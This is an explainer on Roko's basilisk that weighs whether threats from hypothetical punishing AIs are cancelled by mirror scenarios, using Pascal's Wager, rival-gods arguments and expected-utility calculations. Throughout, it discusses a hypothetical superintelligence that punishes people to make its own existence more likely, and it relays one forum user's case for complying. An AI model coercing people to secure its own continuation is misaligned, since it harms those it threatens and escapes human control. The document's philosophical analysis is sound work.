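# Can Threats from Hypothetical Punishing AIs Be Weighed Against Each Other?

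## The argument that a future AI might punish those who did not help it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a powerful AI that, if built, might punish anyone who knew it was possible and did nothing to bring it about. The argument usually concludes that a prudent person should help now. Roko Mijic published the first version in 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum for people interested in rationality and the future of AI. The usual reply is that an AI with the opposite preferences might punish the helpers instead, and since nobody can tell which AI is more likely, the worries cancel. Whether that reply holds depends on where the probabilities come from, what an AI would gain by punishing anyone, and what a person should do if the worries don't quite cancel.

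A threat scenario describes a possible future in which an AI punishes people for not having done something. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk. The hypothetical AI in such a scenario is called the punishing AI, and compliance means doing what it supposedly wants. A mirror scenario supports the opposite advice, such as one in which an AI punishes those who complied.

### The 2010 post

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, founded LessWrong in 2009, and its users often discussed two of his ideas. One was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an advanced AI should pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The other was a new theory of rational choice. On 23 July 2010, Mijic combined the two in a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick".

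LessWrong's later encyclopedia entry on the episode preserves the key passage. Mijic supposed that the arrival of superintelligent AI goes well and leaves a single benevolent system in charge. He suggested that this system might have committed in advance to punish potential donors who knew about existential risks (dangers that could destroy humanity or its future) but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would bring in more donations, which would make the good outcome more likely. He granted that the punishment would be unjust.

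It is odd to suppose that an AI could influence donors who lived before it did, and the argument that it could draws on decision theory. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes. Logical decision theories, which include Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, judge the procedure that produces a decision, including that procedure's effect on anyone who predicts it. The two approaches give different advice in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and leaves the other with nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defection because it pays more whatever the copy does, so both copies get $1. A logical decision theory recommends cooperation because the copies will choose alike.

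Mijic noticed that the same link might make threats possible. An example on LessWrong involves Alice, who lives now, and Bob, who will live later. Alice can read Bob's program in advance, and it has him treat her well if she left him a large sum of money and badly if she did not. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay, even though he has never spoken to her. This is acausal extortion, a supposed threat that involves no message and works only because the victim and the threatener reason about each other. It fails if Bob follows causal decision theory, because Alice will already have chosen by the time he can act, and she can see from his program that he will not bother to reward or punish her.

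Mijic thought the argument showed that nobody should build an AI of the kind Yudkowsky had proposed, not that people should pay. Rob Bensinger stressed this point in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015). When a commenter objected that threats would sooner produce an angry mob than more donations, Mijic answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." The familiar version, in which fear of the AI is a reason to help it, came from websites retelling the story. Bensinger found that these websites cited no example of anyone using the argument to raise money.

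Yudkowsky replied to the post angrily, deleted it and banned the subject from the site for five years. Commenters had promptly rejected the argument, but the ban drew far more attention than the post had, and many outsiders took it as proof that LessWrong's users believed the argument. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never thought Mijic's scenario correct, but had worried that some unknown variant might work and saw no benefit to anyone in hearing about it. The argument still frightened some people. Mijic mentioned one at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation Yudkowsky had helped found. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post of May 2023, the site's moderators hear from a new worried user about once a month.

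### Two punishing AIs under one name

Mijic's AI is benevolent, but it punishes a few people because its earlier or more likely arrival would benefit many others. Later discussions often concern a different system. In *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the LessWrong user Horosphere gives a working definition of it as a superintelligent AI with more or less any goal, which it can pursue only if it exists. Such an AI would punish people to make its own existence more likely. Horosphere considers Mijic's original AI unlikely and believes that the later one is roughly what most LessWrong users now mean by "Roko's basilisk".

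The change to arbitrary goals avoids Yudkowsky's objection to the original argument, which was that an AI built around human values would reject threats and cruelty because people reject them. But "an AI with any goals" describes an enormous number of possible systems, and a person who wanted to comply would have to know which of them to help.

The two versions also differ on what counts as help. Mijic's AI wanted donors to pay for the reduction of existential risk. The AI in the later version supposedly wants to make its own existence as certain as possible, and Horosphere takes compliance to mean speeding up AI development, even at the expense of work on safety. Someone who funded safety research to satisfy the first AI might delay the second. So the two most popular forms of the threat scenario already call for partly opposite actions, even before anyone invents an AI that makes the opposite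 threat.

### The argument in steps

In its familiar form, the argument runs as follows.

1. A punishing AI may come to exist.
2. It would want people in its past to have helped bring it about.
3. It would punish those who knew of it and did not help.
4. It could tell who they were.
5. The expected harm of not helping is greater than the cost of helping.
6. Therefore it is prudent to help.

Mijic accepted something close to premises 1 to 4 as a conditional (if people build this kind of AI, it will punish those who did not help it) and concluded that people should build a different kind.

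Premise 5 relies on the notions of credence and expected utility. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The simplest rule for using expected utility is to multiply the best estimates of probability and value and pay whenever the product is worth the price. This rule is one of several options in the LessWrong post *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?*.

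Suppose, using invented figures, that a person would lose 100 units of whatever they care about by helping and 1,000,000 units by being punished, and that helping would certainly avert the punishment. Suppose also that they assign a probability of 1 in 5,000 to premises 1 to 4 all being true. The expected loss from not helping is then 1,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 200 units, which is more than the 100 units lost by helping, so helping is the better choice.

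If a mirror scenario, in which an AI punishes those who helped, has the same credence and the same penalty, helping has an expected loss of 100 + 200 = 300 units, against 200 for doing nothing, so the argument no longer favors helping. If the credence in the mirror scenario falls to 1 in 20,000, the expected loss from helping is 100 + 50 = 150 units, and helping is again the better choice. A mirror scenario therefore defeats the case for helping only if its probability is close enough to that of the original, and most of the dispute is about whether anyone can show that it is.

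The credence used in this calculation is the credence that all four premises are true, so it can be no higher than the credence in the least likely premise. Most objections try to lower it by arguing against one of the premises.

A commenter on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* objected to premise 1, observing that people who fear AI mostly expect a dangerous system to be indifferent to humans, and that it would take further bad luck to get one intent on hurting them. Objections from ignorance apply to premise 2, since nobody knows which present acts a future AI would count as help. Premise 3 has been criticized the most. It is a problem for the benevolent version because punishing people is not benevolent, and for both versions because, as Yudkowsky explained in 2014, an AI that already exists gains nothing by spending resources on punishing past conduct. Premise 4 requires the AI to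 work out from surviving records who had considered the argument and what they then did. If those people had died, the AI could reach only copies of them, and the same commenter asked whether it could ever be rational to punish a copy because the original had imagined that one might exist.

The mirror objection targets premise 5. Someone who raises it can accept the claims about the punishing AI's existence, motive and knowledge and still deny that helping is the safer course. People who think very small probabilities should not govern decisions also reject premise 5, for a different reason. Some dispute the step to the conclusion, because a person can adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, whatever the consequences in a particular case. If the AI can foresee that policy, premise 3 is also weaker, since threatening such a person achieves nothing.

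### Pascal's Wager and Pascal's mugging

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that a person who cannot settle by reason whether God exists should live as a believer. If God exists, the believer gains infinite happiness. If not, the believer has given up something finite. An infinite gain multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the wager favours belief however small the credence. The argument about AI similarly recommends an act because of what is at stake, without first showing that the outcome is likely. The title of the anthropologist Beth Singler's article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* suggests this comparison. The AI argument also faces the Wager's best-known difficulty, the problem of possible rival gods. But its stakes are normally finite, if very large, so the size of the credence matters, as does any difference between the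 credence in a threat scenario and in its mirror. The AI would also have to be built by people, whereas nobody brings God into existence by betting on him. If everyone capable of building the AI refused, premise 1 would be false.

Pascal's mugging resembles Pascal's wager, but its stakes are finite. Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 with a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside our world to harm an unimaginably large number of people. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the threat into an offer, with Pascal himself as the victim. Dylan Balfour summarises that version in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. The mugger promises a reward so large that handing over the money has the higher expected utility, even though Pascal hardly believes him, and the mugger can always promise more. Many people take the case to show that something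 is wrong with simply maximising expected utility. Balfour adds a version closer to the AI argument than Bostrom's, in which the mugger appeals to research on existential risk and humanity's long-term future, so the credences, though tiny, rest on plausible facts.

The punishing AI differs from Pascal's mugger in two ways, the first of which supports the case for cancelling and the second of which counts against it. First, the mugger speaks to Pascal in person, which gives Pascal at least some evidence to assess, if only about what sort of man makes such promises. The punishing AI has sent no message, so its supposed victim has to imagine the threatener, the demand and the penalty, and could as easily have imagined the reverse. Second, there is no evidence for the mugger's claim to magical powers, while companies are openly trying to build superintelligent AI. This makes premise 1 more credible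 than the mugger's story, but it gives no comparable support to premise 3. Evidence that people may build a very capable AI is not evidence that the AI will punish those who failed to help, and it supports the AIs in the mirror scenarios equally.

### A recent exchange on LessWrong

The fullest recent argument over whether the scenarios cancel began with a question that Horosphere had posted online by January 2026. Horosphere asked for a single, reasonably clear reason not to worry about acausal extortion, one more persuasive than the standard reasons for refusing Pascal's mugger. Several users offered one. The longest discussion was about rival AIs with incompatible demands, a point that a user called Interstice pressed. Horosphere remained unconvinced and later collected the replies, with answers to them, in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, which was online by late April 2026.

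Among these discussions, the follow-up is the most developed defence of the argument's conclusion that helping is prudent. Horosphere argues that LessWrong's users agree the threat fails but disagree about why, that none of their objections is decisive alone, and that a person who has already thought hard about the threat would therefore be safer complying. Horosphere does not claim to know that a punishing AI will exist. Horosphere was already badly worried when writing the post, which warns readers that parts of it may distress them.

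That inference is weak because objections can be jointly strong without being individually decisive. If four independent objections each had an even chance of being sound, and any one of them would defeat the argument, the argument would have a 1 in 16 chance of surviving. A commenter on the post made the related objection that an extreme harm cannot outweigh everything else unless it is also likely enough. Horosphere replied that a very powerful counterargument would suffice in place of a proof, but that none had yet appeared. The disagreement with Interstice is narrower and harder to settle. Horosphere believes that the simple threat scenario deserves more credence than the scenarios that reverse it, while Interstice believes that nobody knows enough about future AIs to say so.

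## How opposite scenarios are made, from rival gods to rival AIs

Every threat scenario has four parts: an agent, the conduct it responds to, the reward or punishment it gives, and its motive. Changing just one part often reverses the advice. In the table below, the top row is the familiar version of Roko's basilisk and the other rows are mirror scenarios.

| Agent | Conduct it responds to | Response | Possible motive | Advice |
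|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI | Not helping to build it | Punishment | It wants to make its existence more likely | Help |
| An AI | Helping to build it | Punishment | It would rather not exist | Don't help |
| An AI | Refusing to help build it | Reward | It values caution about powerful AI | Don't help |
| A rival AI | Helping the first AI | Punishment | It hates the first AI | Don't help the first AI |
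| Any powerful AI | Giving in to a threat | Punishment | It wants threats to stop working | Ignore all such threats |

The conduct and the response determine what a scenario gives people reason to do, while the agent and the motive affect how believable it is. Mirror scenarios are therefore easy to produce but hard to evaluate. Anyone can replace "did not help" with "helped", but an AI that wants to exist has no obvious reason to punish the people who built it. The reversed scenario usually needs a new motive, which may be more or less plausible than the original.

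Suppose a rival, AI B, wants to exist just as much as AI A does and punishes everyone who did not help B. If wanting to exist makes A more credible, it does the same for B. A person who gives time and money to A then has less left for B. One reply to Horosphere's question on LessWrong described a more hostile pair, in which each AI hates the other and B punishes people for having helped A.

A reward for refusing can offset the first AI's threat as much as a punishment for helping can. With the invented figures used earlier, refusing has an expected loss of 200 units. If a second AI, with the same credence, gives refusers a reward as large as the first AI's punishment, anyone who helps the first AI gives up an expected 200 units of reward on top of the 100 units lost by helping. The total is 300, the same as if the second AI punished helpers.

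The AI in the bottom row punishes anyone who gave in, no matter which AI they helped. A commenter in the same discussion claimed to have already committed to opposing agents that make such threats, along with anyone who supplies them. Horosphere asked whether there might then be an infinite hierarchy of enforcers, each committed to punishing those below it, with a basilisk on every even-numbered level. For any AI that punishes people for yielding, someone can imagine another that punishes them for holding out, so counting the scenarios on each side does not show whether yielding is safer.

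### Four entities and an angel

Another commenter tried to calm Horosphere by listing four hypothetical entities. Entity A punishes people who tried to prevent it from existing. Entity B punishes people who did not try to prevent A. Entity C punishes people for wasting time on this kind of speculation, and entity D rewards them for it with unlimited free ice cream. The commenter asked why anyone would worry about A but not the others, and concluded that singling out any of them is crazy.

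The list helps readers avoid taking A for granted, but only B is a reason against giving in to A. Someone deciding whether to help A has already done what C and D respond to, so C's punishment and D's ice cream will be the same whatever they decide. Neither affects the choice, though C might be a reason to stop thinking about it. Entity A is also gentler than the usual basilisk. It punishes people for getting in its way, so a person who ignored it would be safe.

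The same test applies to another reply in the discussion: "For every Basilisk, there could be as likely an angel." If the angel is equally kind to everyone, it adds the same amount to the value of helping and of refusing, so the difference between them doesn't change. An angel counts against compliance only if it treats people who refused better than people who complied. Horosphere objected that there are reasons to think a basilisk more likely than a benevolent intelligence. But even if the two were equally likely, the angel would still have to favor people who refused in order to offset the basilisk's threat.

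Ben Roth's 2022 short story *Roko's Wager* describes an opposite scenario in which the AI has a motive. Engineers who took Roko's basilisk seriously succeed in building it after decades of work. The AI runs the world with a small part of its abilities and is hopelessly bored. It will not end its own existence, because too many innocent people now depend on it, so it takes revenge on the people who created it instead.

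The engineers in the story accepted the argument for compliance, and acting on it harmed them. The story is not evidence that an AI would resent existing, but the original scenario also began as speculation about a motive. The two scenarios differ less in their evidence than in how natural the motive sounds. Horosphere thinks a future AI is more likely to want to exist than not. If so, Roth's AI deserves less credence than the basilisk, although how much less is hard to say.

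Roth opens with Pascal. His narrator wonders whether God might punish people who professed faith without sufficient evidence and reward those who withheld belief. Philosophers have long proposed gods of this kind.

### Rival gods

In 1746 the French philosopher Denis Diderot replied to Pascal's Wager that "An Imam could reason just as well this way." He meant that the argument supports any religion that promises an infinite reward, and those religions contradict one another. This became known as the many-gods objection.

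Alan Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Pascal's Wager*, traces later versions of the objection. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1982 that the church offering salvation might turn out to be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. James Cargile had already shown in 1966 that the objection doesn't need an existing religion. He described infinitely many possible gods in one sentence: for every real number, there could be a God who likes contemplating that number more than anything else.

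Rival gods do not automatically help a person who would rather believe in none of them. Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (2018), imagines one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims. Christianity and Islam then each offer a chance of infinite happiness, and unbelief offers none. Unbelievers need a god who saves them and excludes believers, because adding a god who saves everyone would give unbelievers one way to be saved and each group of believers two.

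Jeff Jordan, a philosopher who defends the Wager, traced this god's first appearance in the debate to an 1898 essay on Pascal by Leslie Stephen. In the eighteenth century, David Hume had similarly written that a God who took offence at human folly would have compassion only for philosophical sceptics. Yudkowsky's version, in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, is a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. Michael Martin went further in 1983 with a "perverse master" who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards them for declining. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober replaced the god with undiscovered laws of nature that give atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists the opposite. Jackson and Rogers (2019) call this possibility "Atheism+" in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*.

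Duncan's point about two gods also applies to AIs. Suppose that a person can help the basilisk, do nothing, or hinder it, and that the only mirror scenario is entity B, an AI that punishes everyone who did not hinder the basilisk. Helpers risk punishment by B, hinderers risk punishment by the basilisk, and people who do nothing risk both. Doing nothing is therefore worse than helping. With the earlier figures and equal credences, its expected loss is 400 units, compared with 300 for helping.

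An AI that punishes people for giving in to threats makes the opposing threats balance again, if everyone who hinders the basilisk does so out of fear of B.

| | The basilisk exists | Entity B exists | An AI that punishes yielding exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the basilisk | Safe | Punished | Punished |
| Do nothing | Punished | Punished | Safe |
| Hinder the basilisk | Punished | Safe | Punished |

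If we assign all three AIs the same credence and penalty, each option has an expected loss of 400 units from punishment. The options then differ only in their ordinary losses, and doing nothing has none. In the simpler mirror scenario, an AI punishes only helpers, so it also spares a person who does nothing. A reply to the basilisk has to specify which of these mirror scenarios it uses.

Martin took a different approach in his 1990 atheist's wager. He argued that if a benevolent God exists, a good life earns heaven whether or not the person believed, and if there is no such God, a good life still leaves a good legacy. Martin changed the conduct that God responds to rather than reversing Pascal's advice, so belief no longer affects the outcome. Similarly, an AI that judged people by how they had treated others would give nobody a reason to help build it or to avoid doing so. But Martin had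 to assume that God is just, and people frightened of a punishing AI do not assume that about the AI.

### What infinite payoffs do

The usual mathematics of Pascal's Wager adds plus infinity and minus infinity to the ordinary numbers. Any chance above zero of an infinite reward then has infinite expected utility, so all gods who offer one and have a nonzero probability count equally. Gods who offer only finite rewards don't affect the choice, as Hájek observes of Kali and Odin in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*.

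Duncan calls the resulting argument the Ambitious Many Gods Objection. Under this argument, a sceptic only has to grant that a god who saves sceptics might exist for unbelief to have infinite expected utility too, even though hardly anyone thinks such a god is likely.

Infinite punishments complicate the comparison. Jackson and Rogers describe a case in which the Christian God rewards Christians infinitely and punishes everyone else infinitely, and the Muslim God does the same for Muslims. The expected utility for a Christian or a Muslim is then plus infinity added to minus infinity. For an atheist it is minus infinity, but if Atheism+ is added, which gives atheists an infinite reward, theirs also becomes plus infinity added to minus infinity.

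That total is undefined, not zero. Infinity plus one equals infinity, so if infinity minus infinity were zero, subtracting infinity from both sides would leave one equal to zero. Removing infinitely many coins from an endless row can also leave different numbers of coins. Removing all of them leaves none, removing all but the first five leaves five, and removing every second coin leaves infinitely many.

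When two options tie at a finite value, a person can choose whichever is cheaper or more pleasant. When the expected utilities are undefined, there is no tie, because the rule of maximising expected utility does not rank the options at all, even as equals. Two options that both have a value of plus infinity are formally equal, but they do not behave like an ordinary tie either. Adding five dollars to one of them leaves its value at infinity, so the extra money does not make it the better option.

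Derek Leben's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020) considers the view that people should never create general AI because it might destroy humanity, a loss he is willing to treat as infinite. Leben points out that humanity might also die out because it had not created AI. If both dangers are plausible, he argues, the two infinite losses cancel, and the finite benefits of AI, such as ending poverty and disease, justify building it.

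Finite benefits such as the end of poverty can't settle whether to build AI if building it and not building it both have an expected value of minus infinity. Adding a finite benefit to minus infinity still gives minus infinity, and the difference between the two options is undefined. Leben could replace the infinite losses with very large finite ones, but then he would have to show that the two dangers are almost equally probable, and he requires only that each be plausible.

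The same reasoning applies to a person who gives the AI's punishment infinite weight. If they have any credence in a mirror scenario with an infinite penalty, expected utility gives them no reason to comply or to refuse. This is less reassuring than a true cancellation, but it means that infinite stakes don't make compliance the only prudent choice.

Infinite rewards make it hard to compare actions by expected utility, even with a single god. Antony Duff and Hájek pointed out that a person could toss a coin and believe in God only if it landed heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so tossing the coin has the same expected utility as believing outright. So does going out for a hamburger, as long as there is some chance that the person will end up a believer anyway. The same problem arises if the infinite reward is for helping an AI. Since this method rates going out for a hamburger as highly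 as believing in the god or helping the AI, there is little reason to trust it for comparing rival gods or rival AIs.

*Pascal's Mugging* distinguishes infinite stakes from enormous but finite ones, the contrast that matters most for threat scenarios. Yudkowsky thought the original Wager easy to answer with rival gods, because "Infinities, being featureless and blank, are all the same size." (Strictly, the expected value is undefined when rewards and punishments are both infinite.) That answer doesn't work for finite stakes this large, because an AI that calculated exactly would act on whatever tiny difference remained between the probabilities. A punishing AI's threats are finite too, so a person cannot dismiss them just by pointing out that an opposite AI is possible.

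### Making probabilities count again

Defenders of the Wager do not want all gods to count equally either, and they have good examples to support this. Duncan describes an urn with a million marbles, one white and the rest black. One lottery ticket wins if a black marble is drawn, and the other wins only if the white one is. If the prize is a million dollars, everybody should take the first ticket, and it would be absurd to stop caring which ticket one held if the prize became infinite. Jackson and Rogers make the same point with two equally pleasant heavens, where a person has a 0.999999 chance of reaching one and a 0.000001 chance of reaching the other.

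George Schlesinger proposed in 1994 that when the expected utilities are infinite, we should choose the outcome with the highest probability. Joshua Golding suggested a similar rule that year, and either one would let a believer prefer the most likely god. Roy Sorensen objected that Schlesinger's rule was ad hoc, and Paul Bartha agreed in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007) that it needed support. For finite prizes, preferring a better chance of the same prize is one of the axioms from which theorists derive the rule of maximising expected utility. Infinite prizes violate that axiom because every chance of winning one has the same value, so Schlesinger's rule restores a principle that his own number system rules out.

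Bartha's solution was to replace the utility of each outcome with ratios, which he called relative utilities. These measure how good one prospect is compared with another, using a third outcome as a baseline. Salvation can then be infinitely better than any worldly reward, while a one-in-two chance of salvation is only half as good as certain salvation. Probabilities therefore matter again, so the coin toss is worse than outright belief, and a likely god is a better bet than an unlikely one offering the same reward.

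Bartha later used the ratios against the many-gods objection. In his 2012 model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, a person revises their credences in several rounds, raising each god's share according to how good a bet that god looked in the previous round. Bartha accepts only credences that this process would leave unchanged, and he shows that some of them favour Pascal. Graham Oppy, in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, replies that Bartha left out gods who deserve just as much consideration. He argues that betting on a jealous cartel of gods is no worse than betting on the single jealous God in Bartha's model. Oppy adds that anyone who allows infinite utilities should also allow infinitely small credences, which Bartha's method excludes. If a person spread their credence evenly over infinitely many gods, each might get an infinitely small share, and it is unclear what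 an infinite reward multiplied by that share would be worth.

None of this machinery is necessary for a punishing AI. With a finite penalty, the less likely punishment already has the smaller expected loss, so neither Schlesinger's rule nor Bartha's ratios would change the calculation. Bartha's rounds of revision would be harder to justify for AIs than for gods. Whether a particular AI comes to exist depends on what people build, and the fact that it would be a good one to have helped is no evidence that they will build it. (If enough people acted on the thought, it might become more likely, but that is equally true of any AI they chose to support.)

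Duncan makes the probabilities matter again more simply, by giving salvation a finite value, *H*, so large that it outweighs everything on earth. Let *p* be the probability of a god who saves only Christians, *s* the probability of one who saves only sceptics, and *f* the modest net worldly advantage of unbelief. Christianity has the higher expected utility if and only if *p* − *s* is greater than *f* ÷ *H*. Because *H* is enormous, *f* ÷ *H* is practically zero, so the result depends almost entirely on whether *p* is greater than *s*.

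Hájek worries that finite values would start a bidding war, with each sect claiming that its own god offers a greater reward. Duncan answers that *H* represents the idea that salvation is incomparably good, so it shouldn't be read as an exact amount that another sect could exceed. This answer doesn't carry over to threat scenarios, because whoever imagines the punishing AI also chooses the size of the punishment and can always make it larger. Someone who imagines a mirror scenario can do the same, and a fair comparison has to allow this for both AIs.

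The same inequality applies to the AI figures used earlier. Helping means giving up 100 units and the penalty is 1,000,000, so helping is the better choice only if the probability of the threat scenario exceeds that of its mirror by more than 1 in 10,000. The required gap shrinks as the imagined penalty grows. To defend what he calls the modest version of the many-gods objection, Duncan therefore has to show that nobody can tell which god is more probable, and anyone making the AI version has to show the same about the AIs.

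### Are some gods, or some AIs, more likely?

Many defenders of the Wager say that invented gods deserve less credence than gods with a religion behind them. Jordan dismisses the more outlandish ones as having "no backing of tradition." Schlesinger thinks Pascal was writing for people who knew what genuine religion was about. James Franklin argues more narrowly that Pascal was addressing worldly Parisians in 1660, who gave serious probability only to Catholicism and atheism. Paul Saka replies that Pascal's contemporaries knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism, ancient paganism and alleged Satanism, and could easily have imagined more.

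Tradition may be some evidence for a god if it preserves testimony. Duncan accepts that the New Testament gives a Christian god an advantage over the gods sceptics invent. He considers the advantage very small, because the Gospels contradict one another in places and their authors were not eyewitnesses and wrote decades after the events. Cargile's number-loving gods lack even this weak support.

The closest thing Roko's basilisk has to a tradition is its readership since 2010. Horosphere suggests that its notoriety might make the simplest version a Schelling point, an option that separate parties settle on without communicating because it stands out. But this fame doesn't amount to testimony, because no one claims to have met the AI, and Mijic offered only a speculation, from which he drew the opposite of the popular moral. The story could still affect events by influencing the people who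 build AIs. In Roth's version it did, and they ended up building an AI that punished its helpers.

In 1989, William Lycan and Schlesinger offered a second reason for preferring Pascal's God. When several theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. Lycan and Schlesinger argued that an absolutely perfect being is the simplest kind of god, because perfection implies all the other qualities that believers traditionally ascribe to God. Someone who proposes a rival god has to specify what that god likes, what it forbids and why, and each extra detail makes the god less probable.

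But a perfect being might not be the God of the Wager. Duncan argues that a morally perfect god would not deny anyone salvation over an innocent mistake. Philip Quinn had defended a god who would, on the ground that nobody deserves salvation and so nobody can complain about not receiving it. Duncan compares this god to a teacher who gives sweets to every child in the class except one with red hair. None of the children had earned any, but the teacher has still acted wrongly. If Duncan is right, the simplicity of a perfect god is evidence against the policy that makes the Wager urgent.

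Mijic's benevolent AI has the same weakness, since its supposed goodness makes the punishment harder to believe. For an AI with arbitrary goals, "perfect" has no particular meaning, and the AI's attitude to the people of the past would not follow from any single quality. Horosphere might say that the wish to exist is a simple goal that most AIs would share. This would be a new argument about how AIs work, and Lycan and Schlesinger's argument about God does not support it.

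Duncan argues on moral grounds that any god who saves only one group is very improbable, including one who saves only sceptics. Within the small range of probability that remains, scripture counts in favour of the Christian god. But the Wager assumes that the evidence for God is insufficient, which counts in favour of the sceptics' god, because he would at least be rewarding people for respecting the evidence. Duncan doubts that anyone could weigh these considerations precisely enough to find a difference of, say, 0.001 per cent. He concludes that the Wager provides no definite guidance, which is a weaker claim than that the two gods are equally probable.

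Duncan then takes up a case much closer to the punishing AI. A critic might suggest a flawed god, or even a demon, who favours Christians. Moral objections do not make such a being less likely, but Christian scripture describes a perfect God and so does not make it more likely. Duncan sees no reason to rank this being above a flawed one who favours sceptics. Similarly, scripture does not support a punishing AI with arbitrary goals, and perfect goodness does not count against it. The parallel is limited because nobody can inspect a demon's design, whereas people can study existing AIs and the aims of the companies making them. A defender of the basilisk who wants to rank it above its opposite scenarios will have to find a reason in that evidence.

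Jordan also offers a defence that does not require knowing which god is likeliest. He compares the undecided person to Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. He argues that choosing any religion that offers salvation is better than choosing none, just as eating from either pile is better than starving. Hájek replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that an infinite reward might come from something other than a god, such as a machine that provides supreme pleasure whatever people believe. He adds that Martin's perverse master punishes those who wager on him, so picking a religion at random is not obviously safer than picking none.

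Applied to AIs, the equivalent advice would be to help one and hope it is the right one. But the ass can be sure that neither pile of hay is poisoned, whereas a person who helps an AI could be helping one like Roth's, or the enemy of the one that will eventually exist. They would also have to decide what counts as helping, and the two popular versions of Roko's basilisk define it differently.

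## What it takes for two scenarios to cancel

Duncan's inequality compares two gods who offer the same reward. Two punishing AIs may threaten different penalties, so a general version needs five quantities. Let *p* be the probability that refusing to comply leads to punishment, and *q* the probability that complying does. Let *H* be the harm a refuser would suffer, *M* the harm a complier would suffer, and *c* the loss from complying itself, all in the same units.

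A person who refuses has an expected loss of *pH*. A person who complies loses *c* for certain and has a further expected loss of *qM*. Complying is therefore the better choice only if

*pH* − *qM* > *c*

The left side is the net reduction in expected harm from complying, and the right side is what the person gives up to comply. If the two are equal, expected utility theory permits either choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of paying a dollar for an equal chance of winning nothing or two dollars, a bet that a person may take or decline.

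### A worked example

Suppose complying means a certain loss of 1 unit, either punishment would mean a loss of 10¹² units (a trillion), and *p* is 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion). With no mirror scenario, refusing has an expected loss of 1,000 units, so complying is much better. Now add a mirror scenario that is one per cent less likely than the threat. Complying then carries an expected punishment of 990 units, which offsets 99 per cent of the expected loss from refusing. The remaining 10 units are still more than the 1 unit lost by complying, so complying is still better.

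Refusing is at least as good as complying only if the remainder is no more than 1 unit, so *q* can fall short of *p* by at most 10⁻¹², or 0.1 per cent of *p*. When the two penalties are equal, the largest permissible shortfall, as a share of *p*, is *c* ÷ *pH*, the loss from complying divided by the expected loss from the threat alone. The table keeps *p* at one in a billion and varies the other figures.

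| Penalty on each side | Cost of complying | Largest shortfall in *q* before complying pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 | 0.0000001% |
| 10¹² | 10 | 1% |
| 10¹² | 100 | 10% |
| 10¹² | 1,000 | 100% (no mirror needed) |

Multiplying the penalty by a thousand makes the required match a thousand times closer. It is hard to see how anyone could compare the probabilities of two imaginary AIs to within one part in a million, let alone one in a billion. Raising the cost of complying has the opposite effect, and once the cost reaches 1,000 units the threat fails without any help from a mirror scenario. The argument for complying is therefore weakest when it asks for someone's career or savings, and strongest when it asks for a gesture that costs almost nothing. (A gesture that small is also less likely to count as help, which lowers *p*.)

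The requirement was much easier to meet with the earlier figures. Complying meant losing 100 units, and the threat carried an expected loss of 200, so a mirror scenario only had to be half as likely as the threat to cancel it.

Two equally likely scenarios do not cancel if their penalties differ. If *p* and *q* are identical but the penalty for complying is one per cent milder, the remainder is again 10 units and complying is the better choice. A mirror scenario with half the probability and twice the penalty does cancel the threat exactly. So someone who says that an opposite AI is "just as likely" must also say something about what it would do.

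If the mirror is stronger than the threat, so that *qM* is larger than *pH*, the case for refusing is better than it would be in a tie. For a person choosing only between complying and refusing, refusing can be the better choice as long as the mirror isn't too much weaker than the threat, even if the two scenarios don't match.

### When tiny differences decide everything

The mugger in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, one arrow stands for exponentiation, two for repeated exponentiation, and so on. Even 3↑↑↑3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of threes more than seven trillion layers high. Dividing any ordinary cost by 3↑↑↑↑3 gives a permissible shortfall far smaller than any difference a calculation is likely to produce.

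The AI that Yudkowsky imagined acting on such differences uses an approximation of Solomonoff induction. This method bases a hypothesis's starting probability on the length of the shortest computer program that can express it, with longer programs giving lower probabilities. "Paying saves them" and "paying kills them" are different hypotheses with different programs, so the AI may give them different probabilities. Any difference, multiplied by the number of lives, would outweigh even the fate of the Earth.

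One commenter objected that Yudkowsky might have the sign wrong, since paying the mugger could be what causes the deaths. Yudkowsky replied that a negative difference would be the same problem. The AI would then refuse the mugger, but because of the same remote possibility, and such possibilities would continue to control its decisions. Someone frightened of a punishing AI might welcome a negative difference, because it favours refusing. They should still be uneasy about a method that could have favoured complying just as strongly if one distant decimal place had been different.

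Two other commenters thought the probabilities cancel exactly. Tom McCabe said that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might doom an enormous number of people in some world beyond ours, but that he types it without concern because it is just as likely to save them. Michael Vassar argued that the reversed hypothesis is no more complex than the original and has the same evidence behind it, so nothing makes one more probable than the other. Yudkowsky asked why a program with no bias toward equal probabilities would calculate that they were equal.

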